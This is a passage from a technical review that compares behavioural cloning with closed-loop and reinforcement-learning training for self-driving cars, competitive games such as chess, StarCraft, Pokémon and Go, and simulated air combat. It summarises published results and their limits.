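Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, took Waymo recordings covering more than 100,000 miles in San Francisco and ranked them by difficulty. To do this, they trained a classifier to estimate the chance of a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove the same ten-second segment in simulation.

They compared plain cloning with three methods that train in a simulator. MGAIL is an imitation method in which the policy drives and learns to produce states and actions like those in the recordings. SAC is a reinforcement learning method that uses only a reward. Their own method, BC-SAC, combines the reward with imitation by maximising

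J(π) + λ E[ln π(a | s)]

J is the expected total reward, E is an average over the demonstrations, and λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward penalises the policy for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. The policy learns from both terms in states the demonstrations cover, and mainly from the reward elsewhere.

The table gives the percentage of segments with a collision or a departure from the road, after training on the most difficult tenth of the recordings. Route progress is the distance covered as a percentage of the human driver's.

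| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Unselected | Route progress, unselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97 |
| SAC | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71 |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88 |

The unselected segments come from a different collection, so their failure rates aren't directly comparable with those in the other columns.

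Lu and colleagues highlight that BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL on the hardest segments. It had 55% fewer than plain cloning. However, BC-SAC covered less distance than either imitation method, and it had more failures than MGAIL on unselected driving.

The choice of demonstrations mattered too. Plain cloning failed on 9.74% of the hardest segments when trained on all the recordings, 5.79% when trained on the hardest tenth, which had about one-sixteenth as many segments, and 7.66% when trained on only the hardest 1%. Giving rare situations a larger share of the data therefore helped, as long as enough data remained.

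A failure rate of 3.64% per ten-second segment of unselected driving is about one failure every four and a half minutes. But the simulator used log replay, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements without reacting to the policy's car, so some collisions are hard to attribute. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures each from BC-SAC and MGAIL. In 15 of the BC-SAC failures and 6 of the MGAIL failures, a replayed road user hit the policy's car after the car had left the recorded path.

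### When better predictions don't mean better driving

In the *ChauffeurNet* experiments, plain cloning predicted the human driver's path more accurately than the full version on 10,000 recorded examples (open-loop), but drove much worse in closed-loop tests. The full version had lost some accuracy in ordinary states in exchange for better recoveries. When Bansal and colleagues tested on altered paths instead, plain cloning had larger errors than the version trained with such paths. The open-loop and closed-loop scores therefore disagreed partly because the ordinary test set contained no recoveries.

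Baniodeh and colleagues found better agreement between the two kinds of score. They used the logarithmic loss to train models that predict the movements of eight road users at once, as a sequence of discrete tokens. As they increased training computation, prediction error fell and simulated closed-loop driving improved. The scores may have agreed because all the models shared the same general design. In Cowling's work with a robot arm, they also agreed only within a single type of policy.

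Even among networks of the same design, those with lower prediction error do not always drive better. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained networks to predict a car's path from real camera images, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Prediction error kept falling up to the largest dataset, but in NVIDIA's driving simulator, the distance the car covered before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometre.

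The test used two highway scenarios with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in lane. The researchers partly blame covariate shift for the poor results. The networks had also learned from real images but drove using simulated ones, but varying the training images to reduce this difference didn't help. Enlarging the part of the network that plans the path didn't help either.

Prediction also improved slowly. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error at the end of a three-second path from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. The researchers estimated that a further 5% reduction would take another 273,000 hours. A larger image network matched the 8,192-hour result with about 3,000 hours, so the size of the model limited how much it could learn from the data.

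In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), cloned policies performed better in closed-loop simulation with more data, but their performance approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. Waymo's more favourable scaling results came from models given processed positions and road maps, and Baniodeh and colleagues increased both model and dataset size. These differences could explain why the studies disagree, but no experiment here tests them separately.

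A model can make a good initial plan and still perform poorly in closed loop, where it has to keep replanning as it drives. *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025) describes a model whose planned trajectories at two intersections always reached the goal. In closed loop, the model covered only 76% of the route when going straight and 45% when turning right.

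### Training in closed loop

Behavioural cloning was still the dominant way to train self-driving policies in December 2025, according to NVIDIA's survey, *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (Karkus, Igl and colleagues, 2025). The survey covers closed-loop training, which exposes a policy to the consequences of its actions while it is still learning. It divides the methods according to three choices:

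- The actions can come from the policy itself or from altered demonstrations.
- The next observation can come from a real drive, a simulator or a learned model that generates the scene.
- The training objective can be imitation, reward or both.

*ChauffeurNet* trained on altered demonstrations, while BC-SAC let the policy act in a simulator and trained it with both imitation and reinforcement learning. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) adds recordings of the policy's own simulated driving to its supervised training data and doesn't need reinforcement learning.

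In their survey, Karkus and colleagues explain that closed-loop training has become harder because many new systems go directly from sensor data to actions. A simulator for such a system must produce realistic camera images after every action, which takes a lot of computation, and differences from real images can mislead the policy. *ChauffeurNet* avoided this problem by redrawing a simple map. The survey also finds gaps between published research and industry practice, so academic experiments may not reflect how companies train their cars.

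### Self-play with half an hour of human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method that uses human data mainly to shape the policy's driving style. The policy learns most of its driving skill through self-play, in which a copy of the policy controls every road user in the simulator.

A policy earns a point for reaching its destination and loses one for a collision or for leaving the road. This reward doesn't specify which side of the road to use or when to give way. Policies can therefore become good at driving among copies of themselves while developing habits that people wouldn't expect.

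To prevent this, Cornelisse and colleagues first train a clone, called the anchor, on a small sample of human driving. They then freeze it and train a new policy through self-play, minimising

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ E[KL(τ(· | o) ‖ π(· | o, θ))]

L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, τ is the anchor, π is the new policy and o is its observation. The KL divergence keeps the new policy close to the anchor, and λ sets how strongly. As in DAgger, the average is over states that the new policy visits, but a clone provides the guidance instead of the expert.

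The anchor may give poor guidance in unfamiliar states, but reinforcement learning can correct at least some of its errors, since the final policies drove much better than their anchors. Training used 20 billion simulated steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The table gives percentages from tests on 10,000 new scenarios with replayed human traffic. SMART is an imitation model, and its 52-day version also had closed-loop training.

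| Method | Human driving used for imitation | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5 | 17.9 | 16.8 |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
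| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions to a third of the rate for self-play alone, but vehicles left the road more often. The overall success rate hardly changed, at 96.7% without human data and 96.8% with it.

The policies differed mainly in how they drove. With the anchor, they left larger gaps, gave way at intersections and took 64 steps on average to finish, compared with 38 for self-play alone. Their at-fault collisions were also less severe. The share of those collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

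The 30 minutes counts only the driving used to train the anchor. The simulator also used road maps, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings, so the whole method used more human data than that. The comparison with SMART doesn't isolate the value of self-play, because SMART had far less simulated experience. SMART scored higher for similarity to human driving, at 0.755 compared with 0.725 for the policy with a 30-minute anchor and 0.680 for self-play alone.

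Replayed traffic is also a limited test of how well a policy interacts with people. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly against replayed drivers, with at-fault collision rates of only 0.2–0.3% in the replay test. The rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when every car followed the policy. The policies with anchors had a higher at-fault collision rate, 2.1–2.8%, in the 200 most difficult interactive scenarios.

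### Results from real roads

The failure rates in all these studies come from simulation. Bansal and colleagues also put their full policy in a real car and published videos of it handling turns and stop signs, but they gave no failure rate or distance driven. They concluded that the policy was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. The study that found the 256-hour plateau included no tests on real vehicles because of the effort and cost.

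Waymo conducted its studies itself, using internal driving data. Codevilla et al. and Cornelisse et al. used open-source simulators and said they would release their code, which makes their results easier for others to check. Even so, simulator results are not independent measurements of a car on the road.

Crash statistics from a commercial service would measure the combined performance of its sensors, planning software and safety systems. A low crash rate wouldn't show how much imitation had contributed, or how the learned policy would behave without a fallback. To find out, a company could keep the rest of the car unchanged and compare planners on the same roads, with safety drivers recording every intervention. Bansal and colleagues replaced only the planner in their road tests, but they didn't publish such a comparison.

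## Evidence from competitive games

In a game, the opponent tries to beat the policy, every match ends in a result, and a computer can play thousands of matches. Researchers can also test separately for a ceiling on the policy's performance and for a guaranteed minimum win rate. To look for a ceiling, they compare a clone's rating with the ratings of the players it copied. To test for a minimum, they train an exploiter, an agent trained only to beat the finished policy. If the exploiter wins 90% of its games, the policy's guaranteed win rate can't be above 10%. If the exploiter fails, a better one might still succeed, so the test can't prove that a minimum holds.

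### AlphaStar before and after league training

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing it. AlphaStar's training began with behavioural cloning on 971,000 recorded games by players in about the top 22%. The agent trained only on human games ranked above 84% of human players. This put it in the lower half of the group it copied, where the median player ranks above about 89%.

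DeepMind then trained the agents by reinforcement learning in a league. The main agents played against each other, against earlier versions and against exploiters, which were meant to expose flaws that the main agents could then learn to correct. Exploiters therefore didn't have to be good all-round players. Some trained only to beat the current main agents, and others trained to find weaknesses shared across the league. The final agents reached Grandmaster, the game's top rank, and placed above 99.8% of ranked players.

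Both agents started from the same human games, so the comparison isolates the combined effect of the later training, but not the separate effects of the win-or-lose reward, the extra practice and the exploiters. Human data also influenced the league training, through a penalty that kept the agents close to the cloned policy. The comparison doesn't show why the clone was weaker. It may have reached states missing from the recordings, or it may have copied the decisions of ordinary players. Ladder ranks are averages over many opponents, so they don't establish a minimum level of performance against every opponent.

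### Chess models rated above the players they copied

A model trained by imitation can do better than everyone in its training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 50 million parameters on human games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each network learned only from players below a maximum rating of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in a text record of the moves, without being given the board or the rules.

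The researchers estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths. The networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% of the available points. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

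The two successes depended on the temperature used to choose the network's moves. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move with the probability it predicts for that move. At a temperature close to 0, it nearly always plays the move with the highest predicted probability.

To see why this matters, suppose that k players contribute equally to the training data, and that fᵢ(a | s) is the probability that player i chooses move a in position s. With unlimited data, a perfect clone learns the average:

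f(a | s) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(a | s)

If the clone draws its moves from this average, its expected score over a fixed set of positions is the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's. At a low temperature, the clone instead plays the move with the most support, which amounts to a majority vote.

For example, the players might find the best move in a position 40% of the time, and otherwise choose among six different mistakes, each with a probability of 10%. A clone at temperature 1 finds the best move 40% of the time, but a clone near temperature 0 finds it almost every time. If all the players who went wrong made the same mistake, that mistake would have a probability of 60%, and the clone near temperature 0 would almost always make it.

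Voting can also combine different skills. For example, one player might choose perfectly in half of all positions and at random among ten moves in the other half, while a second player does the reverse. Each finds the best move 55% of the time overall. In any position, their average gives the best move a probability of 55% and every other move 5%, so a low-temperature clone would always choose the best move.

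In the chess experiments, most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games played by the network trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the network's average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to 40.0%, and in some positions by more than five percentage points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

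The researchers think the third network failed to exceed its rating limit because stronger players make less varied choices. In positions that appeared more than 100 times, the variety of moves did decline as the rating limit rose. But the researchers didn't vary the diversity of the games while keeping the players' strength fixed. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size, without the board as input, can't reach a rating much above 1500 whatever games it is trained on.

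### Why voting is different from skill in new states

A vote corrects mistakes only where the demonstrations contain enough good choices to outvote them. The theory in *Transcendence* therefore assumes that every position could appear in the training data and that test positions resemble training positions. It also scores the learner on a fixed set of positions. In a real game, a learner that makes fewer mistakes may reach positions that weaker players seldom reach. This is why removing an expert's errors using recordings alone can require so much data, as Sriraman and colleagues found.

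The chess networks had to generalise, because most positions after about move 15 appear only once in the data. The researchers mapped one network's internal features and found that it grouped positions partly by which side was winning. This may allow it to apply what it learned from one position to a similar one. However, Stockfish did not choose its moves to reach positions that this network would misjudge. The researchers also point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

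These results are evidence that a clone can outperform its best demonstrator, but they don't show how well it will play in a kind of position that none of its demonstrators met.

Choosing the most likely action can also lower the average score a clone is guaranteed against any opponent. Suppose a clone of a good rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 34% of the time, and paper and scissors 33% each. An opponent who always plays paper gains only 0.01 points per round on average. At a temperature near 0, the clone always plays rock, so the same opponent wins every round. Lowering the temperature corrects random slips in chess, but it can ruin a strategy that depends on being unpredictable.

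### Cloning a thousand video games

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) applied behavioural cloning to 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. In each video, the player had displayed a picture of the controller on screen, with the pressed buttons highlighted. A separate network read the buttons and joystick positions from this picture, and these were used as the actions for training.

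The researchers hid the on-screen controller so that the policy could not learn to read the player's current action from it. They also dropped stretches in which the player was inactive more than half the time, because training on all the footage had made the policy predict "no action" too often. Idle stretches had similarly kept Cowling's robot arm from moving.

The policy attempted each of 30 tasks five times. The tasks came from ten games, one of them a sports game, and included boss fights and navigation. The policy completed some tasks in many of the games without further training on any particular game. It did about as well in games that generate new levels each time as in games with fixed levels, so memorising levels can't explain all of its success.

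The researchers also left one game at a time out of the original training, then trained the policy on a limited amount of footage from that game. With 30 hours of footage from an action role-playing game, earlier training on the other games raised the completion rate for combat tasks by 52% relative to a network trained from scratch. A rate of 40%, for example, would become about 61%. The gain was 25% for navigation but only 5% for tasks based on rules specific to that game, so the broad data helped most with skills that many games share.

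None of these tests used an opponent who had studied the policy. The enemies in the combat tasks were built into the games, and the software paused each game while the policy chose its next action. The results are evidence that the policy generalises to new levels and, with some extra training, to new games, but they don't show whether its performance has a guaranteed minimum.

### Pokémon clones against people and exploiters

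Competitive Pokémon is a harder test because both players choose their moves at the same time and some information is hidden. Opponents can easily exploit a predictable player. The website Pokémon Showdown keeps records of human battles, which has made the game popular for research on learning from recorded play.

Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, reconstructed what each player saw in more than 475,000 battles. They compared plain cloning with methods that also learned from the results of the battles. In one such method, a second network estimates how good each recorded decision was, and the policy copies only decisions estimated to be better than its own average choice. The methods that used results clearly outperformed plain cloning with networks of the same type.

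The ratings against people therefore measure agents trained by reinforcement learning, not pure clones. The largest agent trained only on human battles had an estimated 41–58% chance of beating a random opponent on the website, depending on the version of the game. Adding battles between the researchers' own agents raised this to 64–80%, within the top 10% of active players. The agents still sometimes made nonsensical decisions in long battles, especially against rare teams or uncommon strategies, as we would expect if their errors compound in states the training data covers poorly. The human opponents could react during a battle, but they had little chance to study the agents because the accounts were anonymous.

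*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested a pure clone in the official doubles format, in which each side has two Pokémon on the field. The clone learned from games by players rated at least 1200. The table compares it with two hand-written programs and with agents trained by self-play or one of two variants of self-play. Fictitious play picks opponents evenly from a pool of the agent's earlier versions, while double oracle picks them in the proportions given by an equilibrium among those versions. Ratings are comparable only within a column. The number of teams is how many the reinforcement learning agents trained on.

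| Agent | 1 team | 3 teams | 10 teams | 30 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 1463 | 1370 | 1444 | 1361 |
| Rule that picks the most powerful move | 1520 | 1443 | 1466 | 1398 |
| Program that scores several factors | 1621 | 1585 | 1602 | 1544 |
| Fictitious play from scratch | 1717 | 1609 | 1604 | 1538 |
| Clone, then self-play | 1721 | 1736 | 1692 | 1612 |
| Clone, then fictitious play | 1768 | 1689 | 1730 | 1647 |
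| Clone, then double oracle | 1627 | 1708 | 1743 | 1642 |

The clone did worse than a rule that just picks the most powerful move, yet it was a good starting point for reinforcement learning. Its low rating may be partly due to opponents that play unlike people, but gaps in the reconstructed data or the limits of the network may also contribute. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

Angliss and colleagues then trained exploiters against the highest-rated agent in each column. All four agents had started as clones and continued training with reinforcement learning. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of their games against each agent. So although each agent was the best of its group on average, none had a useful guaranteed minimum win rate. This fits the theoretical result that a policy can have a small value gap but a large Nash gap, though the test did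 not include a pure clone.

Human opponents found weaknesses too. The best agent trained on one team won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against a player who had qualified for the World Championships. But strong players learned to beat it after enough games in a row.

### Go programs trained by self-play

Self-play may help because the agent goes beyond the human recordings and generates its own states. Cornelisse and colleagues' simulated cars gained most of their driving skill this way. But during self-play the agent still encounters only the states that it and its training partners produce, and an outside opponent may play quite differently.

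The best-known example involves KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly by self-play and became stronger than the best human players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The adversary, which isn't a strong general player, leads KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until too late, probably because such rings were rare in its training games.

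The adversary won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that chose its moves with almost no search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, the adversary still won 973 of 1,000 games. Searching further ahead doesn't help much if the network misjudges the positions the search reaches.

KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. The original adversary then won only 118 of 2,000 games against an updated version that used almost no search, and none of 400 when KataGo searched more deeply. But after further training, the adversary could beat the updated versions with a similar ring in a different part of the board.

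Further training against known attacks made new ones harder to carry out, but it still didn't remove the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes another adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against a version of KataGo with still more training on such attacks, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

KataGo's losses show that a program can be superhuman against ordinary opponents and still lose nearly every game to one that seeks out positions neglected in training. They don't measure how exploitable behavioural clones are, because KataGo isn't one. Its adversary made only legal moves, and KataGo received accurate board positions. An attacker who alters a policy's input images poses a different problem. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) reduced the average task success of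 cloned robot policies by at least 65% with small changes to the camera images.

### Making self-play harder to exploit

In plain self-play, an agent can cycle through strategies that are all easy to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that always plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) attributes such weaknesses to strategies that can beat each other in a cycle and to agents' tendency to fit recent opponents while forgetting earlier ones.

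Fictitious play addresses both by training each new policy against the average of the opponent's past strategies. If π_k is a player's average after k rounds and β is the best reply to the opponent's average, the update is

π_(k+1) = k/(k+1) π_k + 1/(k+1) β

In rock-paper-scissors, this average approaches an equal mix of the three moves. In larger games, the agent has to learn an approximate best reply by reinforcement learning, so the result depends on how good that reply is. Karthikeyan and Pant use diffusion policies for this step and report low exploitability in simulated racing and pursuit-style games with continuous actions.

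Two of the four Pokémon agents that lost to exploiters had also trained by fictitious play. These two may have lost because Angliss and colleagues used the last reply as the finished policy, whereas the theoretical protection against exploitation applies to the average of all the replies. A reply that does well against the pool of earlier versions may still be easy to exploit.

Self-play data can also prepare an agent for the wrong opponents. When Grigsby and colleagues trained one of their agents on realistic battles against recent versions of itself, it became much better at beating those versions but improved only unevenly against people. In the recorded battles, it seemed to play as if its human opponents were copies of itself. The researchers went back to an earlier version and used deliberately unusual teams instead, which gave better results on the ladder.

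*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) combined cloning, self-play and search. The networks first learned to copy 2.56 million decisions from 122,804 human battles, then improved over 32 rounds of self-play. To cover positions that self-play seldom reached, the software also altered some battles partway through, for example by changing a Pokémon's health, and then played on. Even with the same search, the cloned version won only 19.5% of games against the final one.

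At each turn, the program estimates the outcomes of many pairs of moves and uses counterfactual regret minimization to look for an equilibrium among them. This method repeatedly gives more weight to moves that would have done better than the current mix of moves. The average of these mixes approaches an equilibrium for the part of the game that the program has examined.

Yu compared this equilibrium search with a common search method that doesn't compute an equilibrium, using the same network for both. The common method won 51.7% of 2,048 games between them. Yu then gave an exploiter access to its opponent's strategy and to the normally hidden information. It won 83.6% of games against the common method but only 49.6% against the equilibrium search. The two methods were therefore almost equally strong in direct play, but the common one was much easier to exploit.

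The exploiter made only a limited search for the best reply, so its failure doesn't prove that the program has a guaranteed minimum level of performance. Yu also reports only one training run and didn't test whether training needed to start with cloning. The program won 59% of 150 best-of-three sets against people on Pokémon Showdown. Its win rate didn't fall as a set went on, though three games give an opponent little time to find a weakness.

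## Evidence from air combat

In a fight between two aircraft, the controls are continuous, small errors can grow, and the opponent has an incentive to force the agent into states it handles badly. Most public experiments use simulators, and most of the agents were trained by reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

### Why imitation is attractive and data are scarce

Fighter pilots train in simulators against computer-controlled aircraft. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024), these aircraft usually follow hand-written rules and behave predictably, so instructors have to control much of their behaviour manually. Machine learning could provide more realistic opponents. A realistic opponent may need to follow a particular air force's doctrine, even if that makes it less likely to win, and a pilot can demonstrate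 doctrine more easily than an engineer can write a reward for it. The survey cites a study in which 25 pilots said that basic training needs agents with fixed, predictable behaviour and wanted challenging opponents only for more advanced exercises. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that an agent trained to copy people may be easier to interpret.

Only two of the 24 groups of studies in the survey used imitation learning, while 19 used reinforcement learning and three used evolutionary algorithms. One of the two included air-to-air tasks, and the other covered only flying manoeuvres. The categories aren't exact, since the table lists a report by Gorton's own team under evolutionary algorithms even though its title includes "imitation learning".

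One obstacle is a shortage of usable data. Expert pilots are few, their simulator time is expensive, and their recordings can be noisy, incomplete or classified. Recordings from one project may also be of little use to another, because research groups tend to build their own simulators and no simulator appears in more than three of the surveyed studies. Air forces may train agents on combat recordings without publishing the results, so it is impossible to tell from the open literature how common this is. None of the pilot data in the studies below came from combat.

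The Not So Grand Challenge, funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, has tried to make results easier to compare by having nine companies build opponents for pilot training and test them in a shared simulation.

### Imitation against scripted opponents

*An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compared imitation learning, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two. The simulated aircraft had to catch up with an opponent, keep it in view long enough to lock on, and hit it with a single missile. The opponent followed one of three scripts: flying straight, weaving or circling.

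The expert was the simulator's own rule-based pilot, which steers towards the opponent and launches once it has a lock. Li and colleagues recorded 20 of its successful episodes, about 30,000 pairs of states and actions. Their combined method trains the policy to minimise

(1 − λ) L_RL + αλ L_BC

L_RL is low when a second network, which learns from the rewards, gives the policy's actions high scores. L_BC is the squared error between the policy's actions and the expert's, and α brings the two losses to a similar scale. In the more successful version, λ is 1 when the second network scores the action of a clone of the expert higher than the policy's own, and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore stops imitating the expert when its own action appears better.

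The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the missile hit. TD3 and SAC are standard reinforcement learning methods, and the combined method builds on TD3.

| Method | Straight | Weaving | Circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | 100 | 100 | 96.5 |
| Cloning alone | 100 | 73 | 65 |
| TD3 alone | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| SAC alone | 99 | 98.5 | 76 |
| Rule-based expert | 100 | 100 | 100 |

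Comparing the first and third rows gives the best estimate of how much imitation helped. TD3's 25% is an average over four runs with a standard deviation of 43.3 points, so one run must have always hit and the other three must have always missed. SAC nearly matched the combined method against two of the scripts, so reinforcement learning could solve much of the task without demonstrations.

The clone scored up to 35 points lower than the expert, which never missed. Li and colleagues don't specify how they divided the 20 recorded episodes among the three opponent scripts. If all three were well represented, compounding error is the likely cause of the drop, because the opponents behaved just as they had for the expert. If not, the clone may also have faced an unfamiliar opponent.

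The rewards do suggest that the clone drifted, since they depend partly on staying close to the opponent. Against the circling opponent, the clone averaged −3,055 points, worse than TD3's −2,233, even though TD3 never hit. Li and colleagues argue that the clone lost control as its errors built up, whereas TD3 kept following the opponent but launched at the wrong time.

They also claim that the combined method outperformed the expert. It earned more reward than the expert against the straight and weaving opponents, but less against the circling one, which it occasionally missed. The figures average the best result from each of four runs, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates during training. All the tests used these three scripted opponents, so a hit rate near 100% does not show how well the method would perform against an opponent that reacts.

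### Manoeuvres from a few pilot demonstrations

In *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control* (2024), Sever, Demir and colleagues studied aircraft control without an opponent. They wanted a policy that could perform two aerobatic manoeuvres, the Split-S and the Chandelle, from many speeds and altitudes, but they had very few pilot demonstrations.

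More data came from simulations in which a conventional controller made an F-16 roll, pitch and yaw at the rates measured from the pilot's aircraft, but under different starting conditions. The paper reports 56 simulations with a total of 39,480 samples, although the grid of speeds and altitudes it describes has 147 combinations.

With plain cloning on these data, the aircraft drifted away from the intended path. C-DAgger, a version of DAgger, is meant to correct this. The learner flies while its three rotation rates stay close to the pilot's, and the controller takes over when any of them differs too much. The controller provides every correction, so the method takes no more of the pilot's time. Unlike DAgger, the algorithm as printed stores whatever action the aircraft executed, which is the learner's own action while the learner is flying.

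Taking the square root of their mean squared errors gives a typical error in the rotation rates, shown here in degrees per second.

| Manoeuvre | Cloning | C-DAgger, first round | C-DAgger, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-S | 22.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Chandelle | 7.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The flights that Sever and colleagues plotted began at 750 feet per second and 15,000 feet, well inside the range of the training data. These flights are evidence that the policy could correct its own errors, but weaker evidence that it could handle new conditions.

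Next, Sever and colleagues adapted the F-16 policy to an aircraft designed by Turkish Aerospace Industries. They retrained about a tenth of the network's parameters on one demonstration with 669 samples. The new policy completed both manoeuvres from the same speed and altitude as the demonstration. When they made the aircraft heavier, the policy began both manoeuvres smoothly but couldn't finish them. They solved this by using reinforcement learning to train a second policy that added small corrections to the first one's commands, as in ReCoVLA for robot arms.

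In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, a later study at Turkish Aerospace, Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026) used a pilot's recording as a target instead of a set of actions to copy. A test pilot flew each manoeuvre once in a simulator. The agent earned rewards for matching the recorded orientation and speed at each moment, and learned the necessary commands by trial and error. It could therefore practise in states the pilot never entered.

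Cilan and colleagues normally began training episodes at 4,000 feet. Agents trained this way could also fly a loop from other altitudes, but changing the altitude badly disrupted the lateral loop. A normal loop takes the aircraft through a range of altitudes, so the agent had already experienced them in training, whereas a lateral loop stays at roughly one height. The number of starting conditions can therefore be a poor guide to how many states the training data covers, because one episode may pass through many states where other episodes would start.

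The design also reduced the number of states the agent had to learn about. The agent didn't receive its latitude or longitude, and its heading targets were relative to its initial heading, so it didn't have to learn the same loop separately for each location.

A cloned policy can have low prediction error and still fail in flight, as in driving. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a cloned policy for agile flight had a median error of 0.02 metres per second on 5,000 held-out expert frames, but it failed all 60 of its missions, crashing in 51.7% and running out of time in the rest.

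To find the cause, the researchers replaced the policy's inputs one at a time with the same input from another frame. Replacing the previous command changed the policy's output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. The policy was repeating its last command and making almost no use of the camera image or the goal, much like Spencer and colleagues' braking car. When the researchers withheld the previous command, the policy copied its measured velocity instead. Training with DAgger didn't remove the shortcut on expert frames either.

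### AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

The best-known contests between AI agents and fighter pilots were the AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in 2020. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran them to prepare for Air Combat Evolution, a programme meant to build trust in autonomous combat aircraft. Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one dogfights.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the Lockheed Martin entry, which had three policies for different situations and a fourth that chose between them. Lockheed Martin trained all four with reinforcement learning. Pilots' knowledge influenced the rewards, but the agent did not train by copying pilots' recorded actions, so its success is not evidence for behavioural cloning.

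The simulator gave the agent the exact position, velocity, orientation and remaining health of both aircraft, which is far more information than a pilot would have. This fits the theoretical model in which both players see the whole state, but real aircraft have to estimate much of it. The simulator also replaced weapons with a geometric rule under which an aircraft lost health whenever it was inside a narrow zone in front of its opponent's nose.

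The agent made 50 decisions per simulated second, and a fight could last 300 seconds, so an episode could have 15,000 decisions. For an episode that long, the quadratic bound for discrete actions would guarantee nothing about a clone unless its error rate was below one in 15,000.

Lockheed Martin's agent won all five fights against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, and came second in the tournament. Heron Systems' agent came first. *Reinforcement Learning based Air Combat Maneuver Generation* (Özbek and Koyuncu, 2022) reports that this agent also learned by reinforcement learning and beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The paper concludes that AI is superior to anything humans can achieve, but five fights against one pilot are too few to support this. An agent with a true win rate of 55% would win five independent fights in a row about 5% of the time. Five fights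 also give a pilot little chance to find a weakness and learn to exploit it.

Dogfights are also a narrow test of air combat. Gorton and colleagues point out that most engagements now take place beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors and have to decide when to use radar. An agent that has always been given its opponent's exact position has not practised either skill. Gorton and colleagues recommend that researchers study these engagements more.

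Air Combat Evolution later moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 also known as VISTA. Gorton and colleagues report that an agent controlled the aircraft on several flights against a variety of simulated adversaries, but they give no win rate. The flights tested whether an agent could control a full-size aircraft in real air, which no simulator reproduces perfectly. Because the adversaries were simulated, the results do not show how the agent would cope with uncertain information about a real opponent, or with a pilot who had practised against it.

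### How much could recordings cover?

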